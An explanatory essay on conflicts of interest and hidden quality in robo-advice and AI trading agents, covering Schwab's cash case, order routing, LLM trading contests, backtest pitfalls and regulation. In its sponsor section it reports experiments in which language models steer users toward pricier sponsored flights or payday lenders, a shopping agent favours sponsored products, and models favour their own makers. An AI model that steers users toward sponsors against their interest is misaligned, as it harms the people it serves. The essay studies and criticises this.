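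From March 2015 to November 2018, the portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' assets in cash, according to the SEC findings reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab's disclosures attributed the amount to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". The SEC found that Schwab had set it for business reasons and to make up for the fee it did not charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022). Schwab's own analyses had shown that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without reducing their risk.

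The cost of idle cash is the share of the portfolio in cash multiplied by the yield it gives up. With 10% in cash and a gap of three percentage points, that is

$$0.10\times3\%=0.3\%$$

of the whole portfolio each year. The next table applies the same gap to the lowest and highest cash shares as well, for a client with $50,000.

| Share held in cash | Yearly cost | On $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.18% | $90 |
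| 10% | 0.30% | $150 |
| 29.4% | 0.88% | $441 |

Rival robo-advisers typically charged around 0.25%, so a client with 10% in cash would have paid slightly more for the "free" service. The three-point gap is only an illustration. American short-term interest rates were near zero in 2015, so a client who wanted a better savings account would have given up less than three points for most of the period. A client whose cash would otherwise have been in shares gave up more on average but also took less risk.

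Three Schwab subsidiaries settled in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to pay about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty, and the full $187 million went to the clients. Schwab defended the product as a way for investors to avoid an advisory fee by leaving some of their money in cash.

That defence has some merit, since clients could see the cash on every statement and somebody has to pay for the service. But clients couldn't see why the cash was there, and a client who believes an algorithm put 10% in cash for her benefit has no reason to compare it with a fee.

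Schwab put a fixed percentage of each account in cash, as the law firm Seward & Kissel explains, and the software maintained it without error. A human sales force would have had to persuade clients one at a time to hold that much cash, and some advisers would have refused. Instead, one decision at head office applied to every account. That decision also left internal analyses for the regulator to read, which are better evidence of motive than anyone usually has for thousands of advisers.

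### Where the order goes

Conflicts can also arise after the client or her system has chosen what to buy. Market makers pay retail brokers to send them orders, a practice known as payment for order flow. The payments come out of the profit that the market makers expect to earn on those orders, and the money could otherwise have gone to clients as better prices.

Suppose a market maker is willing to give up $1 of its expected profit on an order for 100 shares. It can fill the order at a price 0.8 cents a share better than the public quote and pay the broker 20 cents, or fill it at a price 0.2 cents a share better and pay the broker 80 cents. Both options cost the market maker $1, but the client gains more from the first. The broker negotiates the split, and the client never sees the alternative.

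The SEC described a very similar case in a 2020 order against Robinhood. Market makers had told Robinhood that customers of other large brokers typically received about four fifths of the money as better prices. Robinhood negotiated to keep about four fifths for itself. The SEC calculated that worse prices cost Robinhood's customers $34.1 million between 2016 and 2019, after subtracting the commissions they saved. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

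That case doesn't prove that payment for order flow generally makes prices worse. Christopher Schwarz, Brad Barber and colleagues tested this in *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* by placing about 85,000 trades, with identical orders at several brokers at the same moment. Buying and then selling a share cost between 0.07% and 0.46%, depending on the broker. Differences in payment for order flow didn't explain this range, because the same market makers gave some brokers' customers better prices than others. A client may therefore gain more by comparing the prices brokers obtain than by avoiding every broker that accepts payments. The EU has nevertheless banned the payments through a 2024 law whose last exemption was due to expire on 30 June 2026.

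Institutions face a similar problem with execution algorithms. Many large brokers own private trading venues, and a broker avoids exchange fees by sending orders to its own venue. The broker's program that splits up a pension fund's order also picks the venue for each piece. *Institutional Order Handling and Broker-Affiliated Trading Venues* (Amber Anand, Mehrdad Samadi and colleagues, 2021) found in detailed order records that brokers routing more orders to their own venues filled a smaller share of their clients' orders and got worse prices, measured against the price at the time of the order.

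The broker's gain can be much smaller than the client's loss. Suppose the pension fund wants to buy 500,000 shares, and the broker saves 0.2 cents a share, or $1,000, by using its own venue. If trading there is slower and the price rises by an average of one cent as a result, the fund pays an extra $5,000. A fund that knew this would pay the broker $1,000 to trade elsewhere. It usually doesn't know, because a bad price on a particular day could have many causes.

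Even a language-model agent that is perfectly loyal to its client can't do much about these conflicts, because the broker's program decides where the client's orders go, and the broker has interests of its own.

### Income that rises with trading

Brokers that earn money on each trade make more when clients trade more. Of Robinhood's $1.27 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, $730 million came from transactions. Options brought in $304 million of that and shares only $86 million, so the broker has much more to gain from agents that trade options than from agents that trade shares.

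Terrance Odean and Brad Barber measured what frequent trading costs clients in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000). They followed 66,465 households at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996, when the market returned 17.9% a year. The average household earned 16.4%, and the 20% that traded most earned 11.4%. Before trading costs, these households did about as well as the others, so their choice of shares wasn't the main problem.

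Trading is far cheaper now. Those households paid about 4% of the amount traded for a purchase and later sale, three quarters of it in commission, and most American brokers have since dropped commissions on shares. But software can trade so often that the total cost is still high. If an agent replaces the whole portfolio 20 times a year, at the costs Schwarz and colleagues measured, the client loses between $20\times0.07\%=1.4\%$ and $20\times0.46\%=9.2\%$ a year.

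Nobody outside the brokers seems to know whether agents raise trading volume. The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors* quotes Matt Chancey, the founder of a tax advice firm, who points out that Robinhood can make more money if trades happen without the customer's input each time. This is a reasonable account of the incentive, though Chancey competes with the product, and it doesn't show that volume has risen. Robinhood's published figures on agentic accounts don't include the number of trades. The forecast that agents could execute 20% of Moomoo's volume doesn't distinguish new trades from trades that customers would have made themselves.

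Some customers may trade less after connecting an agent, such as someone who built one to stop himself selling in a panic. Interactive Brokers launched a similar connection to Claude at about the same time as Robinhood's, but it requires customers to review every order, which probably discourages constant trading. A broker could settle the question with data it already has by comparing how much the same customers traded before and after they connected an agent, alongside similar customers who hadn't yet connected one.

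### What models do when the prompt names a sponsor

An operator can give a language model a conflict of interest through instructions in ordinary English. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants whose owner earned commissions from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but didn't require it. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at roughly half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random each time, so a bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

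Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

They also varied the commission rate and the customer's wealth, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

$$P=\sigma\left(\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s\right)$$

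$P$ is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The sponsored flight costs $c_s$ and the other flight costs $c_n$. The customer's wealth is $w$, and the commission rate is $r$. The model's general bias towards the sponsor is $\alpha$, while $\beta$ is the weight it gives to the customer's money and $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to the company's commission.

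Most models had a strong general leaning, though their choices also depended somewhat on the customer's money. The size of the commission had a much less consistent effect, although models that nearly always chose the sponsor had little room to respond to it. For most of these models, mentioning a sponsor in the prompt was apparently enough, whereas a human salesperson would presumably care whether the commission was 1% or 20%.

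On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The models inferred wealth from details such as the customer's occupation. A trading agent wouldn't need to infer it, because it can read the account balance.

In a harsher test, the system prompt encouraged models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A user in serious financial trouble then asked for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, while every other model tested recommended them at least 60% of the time.

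*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were only following instructions, which is what people want from them, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. It adds that the test is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users today. These points are fair, but the prompt was mild, and Claude's answers about payday loans show that a model can decline to follow a prompt. If models mostly do as the prompt suggests, the client's protection depends on the company that writes the prompt, which the client normally can't read.

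The exact percentages may not be reliable. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of these experiments on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The general result held. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models recommended payday lenders in all 200 trials. But GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, while the original results implied about 71%. Small errors in the first attempt at the replication also changed some rates enormously, and one of them made the sponsored rate look like 4.7%.

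Users also had an easy defence. When they asked the assistant for a neutral comparison table before its recommendation, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 1% on the open models and zero on the other two. An investor could put a similar request in her mandate. It should work best for fees and other plain numbers. A table can't show which fund will do better next year, so a sponsor could still influence that judgment.

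None of these experiments involved investments, and the models in Wu and colleagues' tests came out in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may behave better or worse.

### Influence from outside the prompt

A system can favour sponsors even if its provider keeps them out of the prompt, because sellers can influence what the system reads. *CAVEAT* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that use websites, includes an online shop where some products occupy sponsored places near the top of the results. Without this influence, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low setting bought the best product every time. With sponsored places switched on, it did so only 63.3% of the time. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored place, purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60, although nobody had told the model to favour any product. A trading agent that reads a broker's list of popular shares or a data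 vendor's featured funds may have the same weakness, but this would need to be tested separately.

A system's questions can also reflect a conflict of interest, which complicates the advice that a system should ask when it lacks information. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a simulated shopping assistant that asks mainly about features on which a sponsored product does well. The part of the system that makes the final choice has no information about the sponsor and follows the user's honest answers, but those answers cover only what she was asked. Similarly, an investment provider that earns more from a high-dividend fund could have its system ask at length about income and never mention tax. The simulation shows that this kind of influence is possible in principle, but it does not test whether real customers have been harmed.

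Models may also favour the companies that made them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match good and bad words with the names of AI systems. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all matched the good words mostly with themselves. GPT-4o showed no such preference through the API, where it apparently couldn't identify itself. When the prompt identified it as ChatGPT or Gemini, it preferred whichever one it was told it was. The effect extended to the models' makers and chief executives, and to judgements of job candidates and technology proposals. Whether it would lead a model to buy its maker's shares is unknown, but the question probably matters to investors who ask a model to put money into AI companies.

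Evidence that AI companies' actual products favour their makers is weaker. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash used Google's services up to 2.43 times as often as Amazon's when it wrote programs. But Meta's Llama 3.1 also favoured Google, even though Meta gains nothing from that. Google's services may simply appear more often in the text both models were trained on.

The same explanation could account for models' preferences for particular investments. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that models consistently favour certain products, such as Apple's shares. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) gave models balanced arguments for and against investments and found that most leaned towards technology companies and large companies. The models often kept to their first judgement even as the evidence against it grew. Like the Canadian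 advisers, these models are biased without being paid to favour a product. The client loses whether or not the bias is paid for, but a ban on sponsorship would not remove this kind of bias.

### What a label can do

Disclosure is the traditional remedy for conflicts, and it would have exposed Schwab's. It works less well when a persuasive system does the selling.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

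| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranks them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Accuracy here is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted, and participants who noticed no promotion score zero. The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. Listing sponsored books first had little effect on people, though a similar placement had considerably changed GPT-5.6 Sol's purchases.

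The stakes were low, and the sponsored books were no worse than the rest because the researchers chose them at random. People might take a label more seriously when their savings are involved. An older experiment suggests that disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

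Disclosure works only if consumers have the time and skill to evaluate it and other providers to choose from, as *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026). A client whose agent acts alone reads the disclosure when she opens the account, if at all. The agent then makes choices for months, and she may never see the options it rejected.

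Outsiders also can't easily check whether a disclosure is complete. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search summaries, three times each. The products often changed between identical requests, so a single odd recommendation doesn't prove bias. When they sent the same question to ChatGPT's public website and its developer interface (API) moments apart, the two answers shared on average only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources. A regulator that tested only the API could therefore miss what customers see. The audit didn't look for advertisers' influence, but the question has practical importance because OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and extended them to 31 European markets in August. OpenAI says the advertisements don't influence the answers.

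### The rule the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to examine any technology they used to predict or guide investors' behaviour, and find out whether it put the firm's interests ahead of the client's. If it did, they would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than just disclose it to the client.

Trade groups such as SIFMA, which represents American securities firms, objected strongly, arguing that existing rules already dealt with these conflicts and that the proposal broke with a system built on disclosure. Critics also thought its definition of technology was far too broad, and SEC commissioner Hester Peirce warned that it could include spreadsheets. This was a good objection to the drafting, because a firm that has to clear every spreadsheet will spend its effort on paperwork and may drop tools that help clients.

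On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others without ruling on its merits. A year later, after brokers had opened accounts to AI agents, seven members of Congress urged the SEC's chairman by letter to revisit the issues the proposal covered (Office of Representative Foster, 2026). They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

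The old proposal would probably have covered Schwab's cash setting, since Schwab controlled the program and benefited from the setting. The proposal fits a client's own agent less well because it covered technology that a broker or adviser uses. When a client connects ChatGPT to her account, the broker can say that it isn't using ChatGPT.

### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues would address that gap by imposing a duty of loyalty on the companies behind an agent, including the one that trained the model and the one that offers it to users. They accept that software can't owe the duty itself, and they doubt that courts would impose it on the companies under existing law, because users don't control these companies as a legal principal would. They therefore want Congress to create the duty, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare.

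The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and keep it from steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the user. They could use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. These obligations would apply only when an agent under the company's control acts with a user's authority, and only within the task the user delegated.

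Brokers can already argue, in response to part of this, that the customer chose the agent and directs the account. The proposal covers only agents "under its control," which may help them. When Claude is connected to Robinhood through a separate AI platform, each company could plausibly argue that another company or the client controls the agent.

Cost is a more serious objection. When the US Labor Department extended fiduciary duties to more retirement advice in 2016, industry groups argued that firms would stop serving small savers, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018. Agentic accounts are smaller than most. The average one holds about $1,700, so a 0.25% fee would bring in $4.25 a year, which doesn't pay for much compliance work. Some providers would have to charge more, find other income or close small accounts. However, clients who paid through idle cash or poor prices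 were already bearing a cost, and an open fee would at least let them compare providers' charges.

Schwab's subsidiaries are a harder case for the proposal because they were registered investment advisers, and the fiduciary duty they already owed their clients didn't prevent their conduct. Under the SEC's interpretation, an adviser can generally satisfy that duty by fully disclosing a conflict and getting informed consent. The settlement required a review of Schwab's disclosures, advertising and marketing. The second of the four obligations would be stricter, provided that clients couldn't waive it on the first screen of an app.

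Enforcement would be difficult too. Genasci Smith and colleagues admit that users can't see most breaches and lose little from each one, so few would sue. They propose that companies also report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Such reports would work better for an agent that empties an account than for one that costs every client 0.3% a year.

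Even a well-enforced duty of loyalty would only address disloyal conduct. The Canadian advisers bought the same expensive funds for themselves as for their clients, so most of them would have passed a test of loyalty. A model that overrates large technology companies when nobody is paying for that bias would also pass, and its competence would matter more to its clients than its loyalty.

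## Judging a system by its results

A system that acts in its client's interest can still do its job badly, which is the problem of hidden quality. Most clients try to judge a system's competence from past returns. According to the Hindustan Times, Colin Edsman told the Journal that his Claude trading agents were outperforming most of the accounts he runs himself. Past results are good evidence about execution if there are enough orders, but very weak evidence of investment skill.

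### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how hidden quality can ruin a market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good, but buyers can't tell, so they offer a price that reflects average quality. That is too little for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average quality of the cars still on sale falls, buyers lower their offers, and more owners of better cars withdraw them. In the extreme case, nobody trades.

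Suppose half of all trading systems are good, worth $100 a year to a client and costing $70 to run, while the other half are bad, worth $20 and costing $10. A client who can't tell them apart will pay at most $60, the average value. Good providers would lose $10 on each client at that price, so they leave, and clients who realise this will then pay only $20. If a share $p$ of the systems were good, clients would pay up to $20+80p$ dollars, so good providers could cover their costs only if $p$ were at least 62.5%.

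In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of their goods, but the provider of a trading system may not know whether the system has any skill. If providers and customers are equally ignorant of this, good providers have no special reason to leave the market. But a provider does know how many strategies it tried before picking one, which model it runs, and whether it uses AI.

The owner of a genuinely profitable system also has a reason not to sell it, since trading with it may earn more. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while", according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. If he is right, the systems offered to retail clients are on average worse than the best that exist.

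### How long a client has to wait

Suppose a system earns one percentage point a year less than a suitable benchmark. The gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 points, which investors call the tracking error. If the true gap is $\delta$, the tracking error is $\sigma$ and the years are independent, the average gap over $n$ years has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. By the usual convention, a gap counts as established when it is two standard errors from zero, which requires

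$$n=\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2\times10}{1}\right)^2=400$$

years. Even then the client has only about an even chance of seeing it, because her estimate is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. For an 80% chance she needs about 780 years. Yet the gap matters to her. Over 30 years, earning 5% instead of 6% leaves her with about a quarter less money.

The same formula gives a much better answer for execution. Traders measure an order's cost in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, often against the price when the order arrived. Suppose an algorithm costs two basis points more than it should, and the cost of single orders varies with a standard deviation of 40. Then

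$$n=\left(\frac{2\times40}{2}\right)^2=1600$$

orders. A fund that sends 20 orders a day has that many in 80 trading days, while a private client who places five a month waits almost 27 years.

That calculation assumes the fund knows what the orders should have cost. If it doesn't, it can assign orders at random to two brokers' algorithms and compare them, which takes 6,400 orders in total because both averages are now uncertain. The fund also has to allow for orders affected by the same market move. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who run two platforms for trading agents, found in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that treating each position as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too small. Correcting an error of that size would raise the number of orders needed from 1,600 to 10,000. A large fund could still manage that, so it can judge execution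 by its results, which it mostly can't do with investment skill.

Results can still expose a terrible system. Less than two years of returns is enough to identify one that lags its benchmark by 30 percentage points a year with a tracking error of 20. Risk can be measured much sooner than skill. With $n$ daily returns, the estimate of an account's volatility has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$ of its value, or 4.5% after a year of trading. A client whose portfolio is twice as volatile as requested will know within weeks.

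Any client could look up an adviser's fees without waiting for results. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites Akerlof on how hard it is for retail clients to verify the quality of advice, but it also reports that Canadian households with advisers paid about 2.5% a year. That was about 1.5 percentage points more than the fees on comparable lifecycle funds, which change the mix of shares and bonds as the investor ages. If the tracking error were 10%, it would take centuries to establish a gap of that size from returns alone.

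### The best of a hundred backtests

Because real track records are short, providers often show a backtest, which applies a strategy to past prices. Backtests can cover decades, but a provider can run hundreds and show only the best.

Suppose a provider tests 100 strategies that are all worthless. Each gets a t-value, its average return divided by the standard error of that average. A t-value above 2 looks like skill, and a single worthless strategy has only a 2.3% chance of reaching it. But the chance that at least one of 100 independent strategies does so is

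$$1-0.977^{100}\approx90\%$$

and the best of them has an expected t-value of about 2.5. Investors usually quote the Sharpe ratio instead, which is the average return above a safe investment divided by its standard deviation. Over five years of data, a t-value of 2.5 corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of

$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt5}\approx1.1$$

The American stock market's long-run Sharpe ratio is roughly 0.4. A client who sees only the best of 100 strategies has good reason to be impressed, but one who knows about the other 99 should ask for a t-value of about 3.3. Similar strategies count as fewer than 100 independent trials, so the exact threshold depends on details that only the provider has.

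Language models make this kind of search very easy, because each change of wording in a prompt creates a new strategy. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that corrected its results for the number of versions tried. For one system, FinMem, researchers chose the risk setting that earned the highest return during the test itself. They also repeated the test five times, but repetition measures how much the chosen version's results vary and doesn't correct for the way they chose it.

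Differences between versions can also be due to chance alone. On Barton and colleagues' second platform, agents with identical prompt templates ended up about $3,500 apart. In one case, shifting the start of the same strategy by 15 minutes turned an $88 loss into a $21 gain. Barton and colleagues retracted three of their earlier findings after stricter checks, which is a good reason to take the remaining ones more seriously.

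### Models that remember the answers

Backtests of language models can also mislead because the training data may cover the period being tested. A model trained on text written up to 2025 has learned that share prices collapsed in March 2020 and then recovered. Asked to trade through 2020, it may buy at the bottom because of that training. Giving it only news from before each trading day doesn't solve this, because the information is already in the model.

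Testers have tried several ways to keep a model's knowledge of later events from distorting a test. Telling the model to ignore what happened later has only a limited effect. Hiding company names leaves other clues to the period. A tester can ask the model what it remembers, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is absent. Training a model only on text from before the test period is a cleaner solution if the dates on the text are reliable. However, a client can't use that model's results to judge how well a commercial model trades.

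Xu and colleagues' review includes 16 studies to which the question of what a model might have memorized applies. Eleven of them didn't mention the issue, and none dealt with it fully. Xu and colleagues chose the studies to compare research designs, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in the whole field.

Future information can also enter a test through the choice of shares. FinCon, another system in the review, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that rule at the start of the test, because it depends on articles published during the test.

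The remaining option is to test a model on events that happened after its training ended. That removes most of the memory problem but leaves very little data. Of the ten studies whose longest test with real prices could be dated exactly, eight ran it for less than a year. Costs also matter, however long the test is. When researchers reran the trading system TradingAgents on five shares for a year, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

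### What robo-advice did for investors

Researchers with many clients' records can learn things that a single client can't. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied clients of an Indian broker that had introduced a portfolio tool. The tool calculated how much of each share to hold to balance risk and return. The client could then place the trades.

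Clients who adopted the tool already had more money, traded more and earned better risk-adjusted returns than those who didn't, so simply comparing the two groups would have overstated the tool's benefits. The researchers therefore also compared clients the broker reached when it phoned to promote the tool with clients it called but couldn't reach.

The effects depended on how many stocks clients owned before adopting the tool. Those with fewer than five became better diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those with more than ten hardly changed their diversification, traded more, and on average performed no better. In all groups, the tool reduced but didn't eliminate some common mistakes, such as selling winning stocks too early and keeping losing ones.

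*Who Benefits from Robo-Advising?* (2020), by Rossi and Stephen Utkus, found a similar pattern among previously self-directed investors who joined a large American service that combines software with human advisers. The service moved them out of individual shares and expensive active funds into cheap index funds, and gave them more foreign investments. The investors who gained most were those who had little investment experience, had kept a lot of cash, had traded heavily or had held high-fee funds. Utkus worked at Vanguard, which sells both index funds and robo-advice, but the results agree with the Indian study.

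Both studies find that robo-advice improves diversification, but neither shows that software picks better shares. A client can check diversification and fees from a list of holdings, without waiting for returns. She can also predict roughly how much a robo-adviser would help her; for example, someone who already owns three cheap index funds has little to gain.

### Language models in live markets

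Several groups have tested language models on prices from after the models were trained. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed four months of recent prices for 20 large American companies. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) and *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used live prices and simulated money. The startup Nof1 gave models real money in a contest called Alpha Arena, and customers also gave models real money on the first of Barton and colleagues' two platforms.

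| Test | Period | Starting money | Newest models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | March to June 2025 | $100,000, simulated | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Best model +2.5%, buy-and-hold +0.4% |
| Alpha Arena, crypto | October to November 2025 | $10,000 per model, real | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 6 models gained |
| Alpha Arena, tech shares | November to December 2025 | $10,000 per model and contest, real | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, Grok 4.20 | 6 of 32 accounts gained |
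| Jiang and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | $10,000, simulated | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 −1.0%, DeepSeek-V3 +14.2%, S&P 500 fund +4.3% |
| Barton and colleagues, first platform | February to March 2026 | Customers' own, real | Qwen3-235B | 16.2% of 3,505 accounts gained |
| LiveMACE | April to May 2026 | Simulated | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rankings by return kept reversing |
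| Barton and colleagues, second platform | June to August 2026 | Mostly $10,000, simulated | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus | Fleet lost money overall |

None of these tests included GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol or Opus 4.8, the models in Robinhood's demonstration.

StockBench has the most favourable results, though Chen and colleagues describe them inconsistently. They say in their abstract that most models struggled to beat buying and holding, but in their results 8 of 13 models earned a higher return than that benchmark. The best model led by only 2.1 percentage points, and with a tracking error of only 5% a year, luck alone would typically move a model almost three points from the benchmark over 82 trading days. The models also started in cash, while the benchmark was fully invested from the first day, so a model would have missed part of the market's fall in April 2025 simply by being slow to buy.

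Alpha Arena's crypto season has a similar problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won by gaining 22% in 17 days. An account with annual volatility of 100%, about that of bitcoin with double leverage, typically moves that much in that time. At that volatility, the best of six unskilled traders would gain about 27% on average, before costs. ChatGPT's last-place result is harder to explain by luck. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts its loss at 63%, while the final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* implies 59%. Either loss is almost three standard deviations at the same volatility, so the account took far more risk, traded badly, or both.

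In the next season, the systems traded tokens that track American technology shares. Eight models each entered four contests, and together they lost about a third of their money. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reproduces a post in which Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, announced that Grok 4.20 had made money in all four. The other seven models therefore made money in only two of their 28 attempts. A month earlier, the older Grok 4 had lost roughly half its money.

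Frequent trading probably explains some of the losses. In one contest, Grok made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Yet Qwen had won the crypto season with only 43 trades, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). A client who had chosen Qwen because it traded rarely would have seen it trade far more often within a few weeks.

DeepSeek-V3 was just as inconsistent, coming first in Jiang and colleagues' test but finishing slightly behind buy-and-hold in StockBench. Jiang and colleagues blame the poor results of GPT-5 and Claude on a tendency to repeat the market's consensus and on muddled reasoning when there was too much news. Both explanations are plausible but rest on a single seven-week run. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days and found that a high place in LMArena, a general ranking based on users' votes,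 did not mean better trading.

Barton and colleagues provide the most useful evidence for a client trying to choose the best-performing agent. On their second platform, an agent's rank in one period was almost uncorrelated with its rank in the next (+0.018, where 1 would mean the same order). They also gave three models, including Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.7-plus, the same 416 trading situations from the platform's records. Each model's average shortfall from the best achievable result was between 2.63% and 2.64%. Claude cost $204 to run and Qwen $8, but the extra spending brought no measurable improvement, at least in these situations, which all came from a single week.

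In the last week of the record, 15% of the second platform's active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Barton and colleagues drew that sample from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent good traders. But the agents' simulated accounts did not include some trading costs, so the agents would have done worse with real money.

Returns also depend on the settings the client chooses, so a client who judges the model by her returns is partly judging her own choices. On that platform, agents set to follow price trends at the highest trading frequency held about 11% of all positions but accounted for 62% of liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because its losses have nearly used up the collateral.

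Systems with nearly equal returns can behave differently. In the part of LiveMACE that tested whether models followed trading rules, GPT-5.4 gained 5.74% and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.77%. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 out of 1 for following the rules, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85.

These contests are limited evidence against AI traders. Jim Moran, whose blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, considers most too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He thinks the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund with private research and better execution. At least one model made money in each of the 11 contests, but the median model made money in only two. Azhang says language models can't make money without a lot of supporting software, which his company plans to sell.

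Forecasts may be a better test than profits because each one is soon right or wrong. Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund based on language models, reports that ChatGPT predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates correctly 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. If guessing were right 50% of the time, about 30 independent forecasts would be enough to distinguish that result from chance. But most large American companies beat analysts' estimates in a normal quarter, so if the test counts beats and misses, a program that always predicted a beat might score just as high.

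### False claims about AI

Providers are tempted to overstate the quality of their systems when clients can't judge it. On 18 March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about AI. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC found that it had no such capability. Delphia kept making the claim even after admitting to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not built an algorithm to use client data. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings.

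In October 2024 the SEC settled with Rimar Capital and two of the people behind it. Rimar had raised almost $4 million from 45 investors with false claims about an AI platform that traded for clients. The penalties came to $310,000.

These cases were relatively easy to prove because the claims concerned facts about the present, such as whether a firm had an algorithm that used client data. A claim like "Our AI beats the market by a point a year" is far harder to disprove, since by the earlier calculation disproving it could take centuries of returns.

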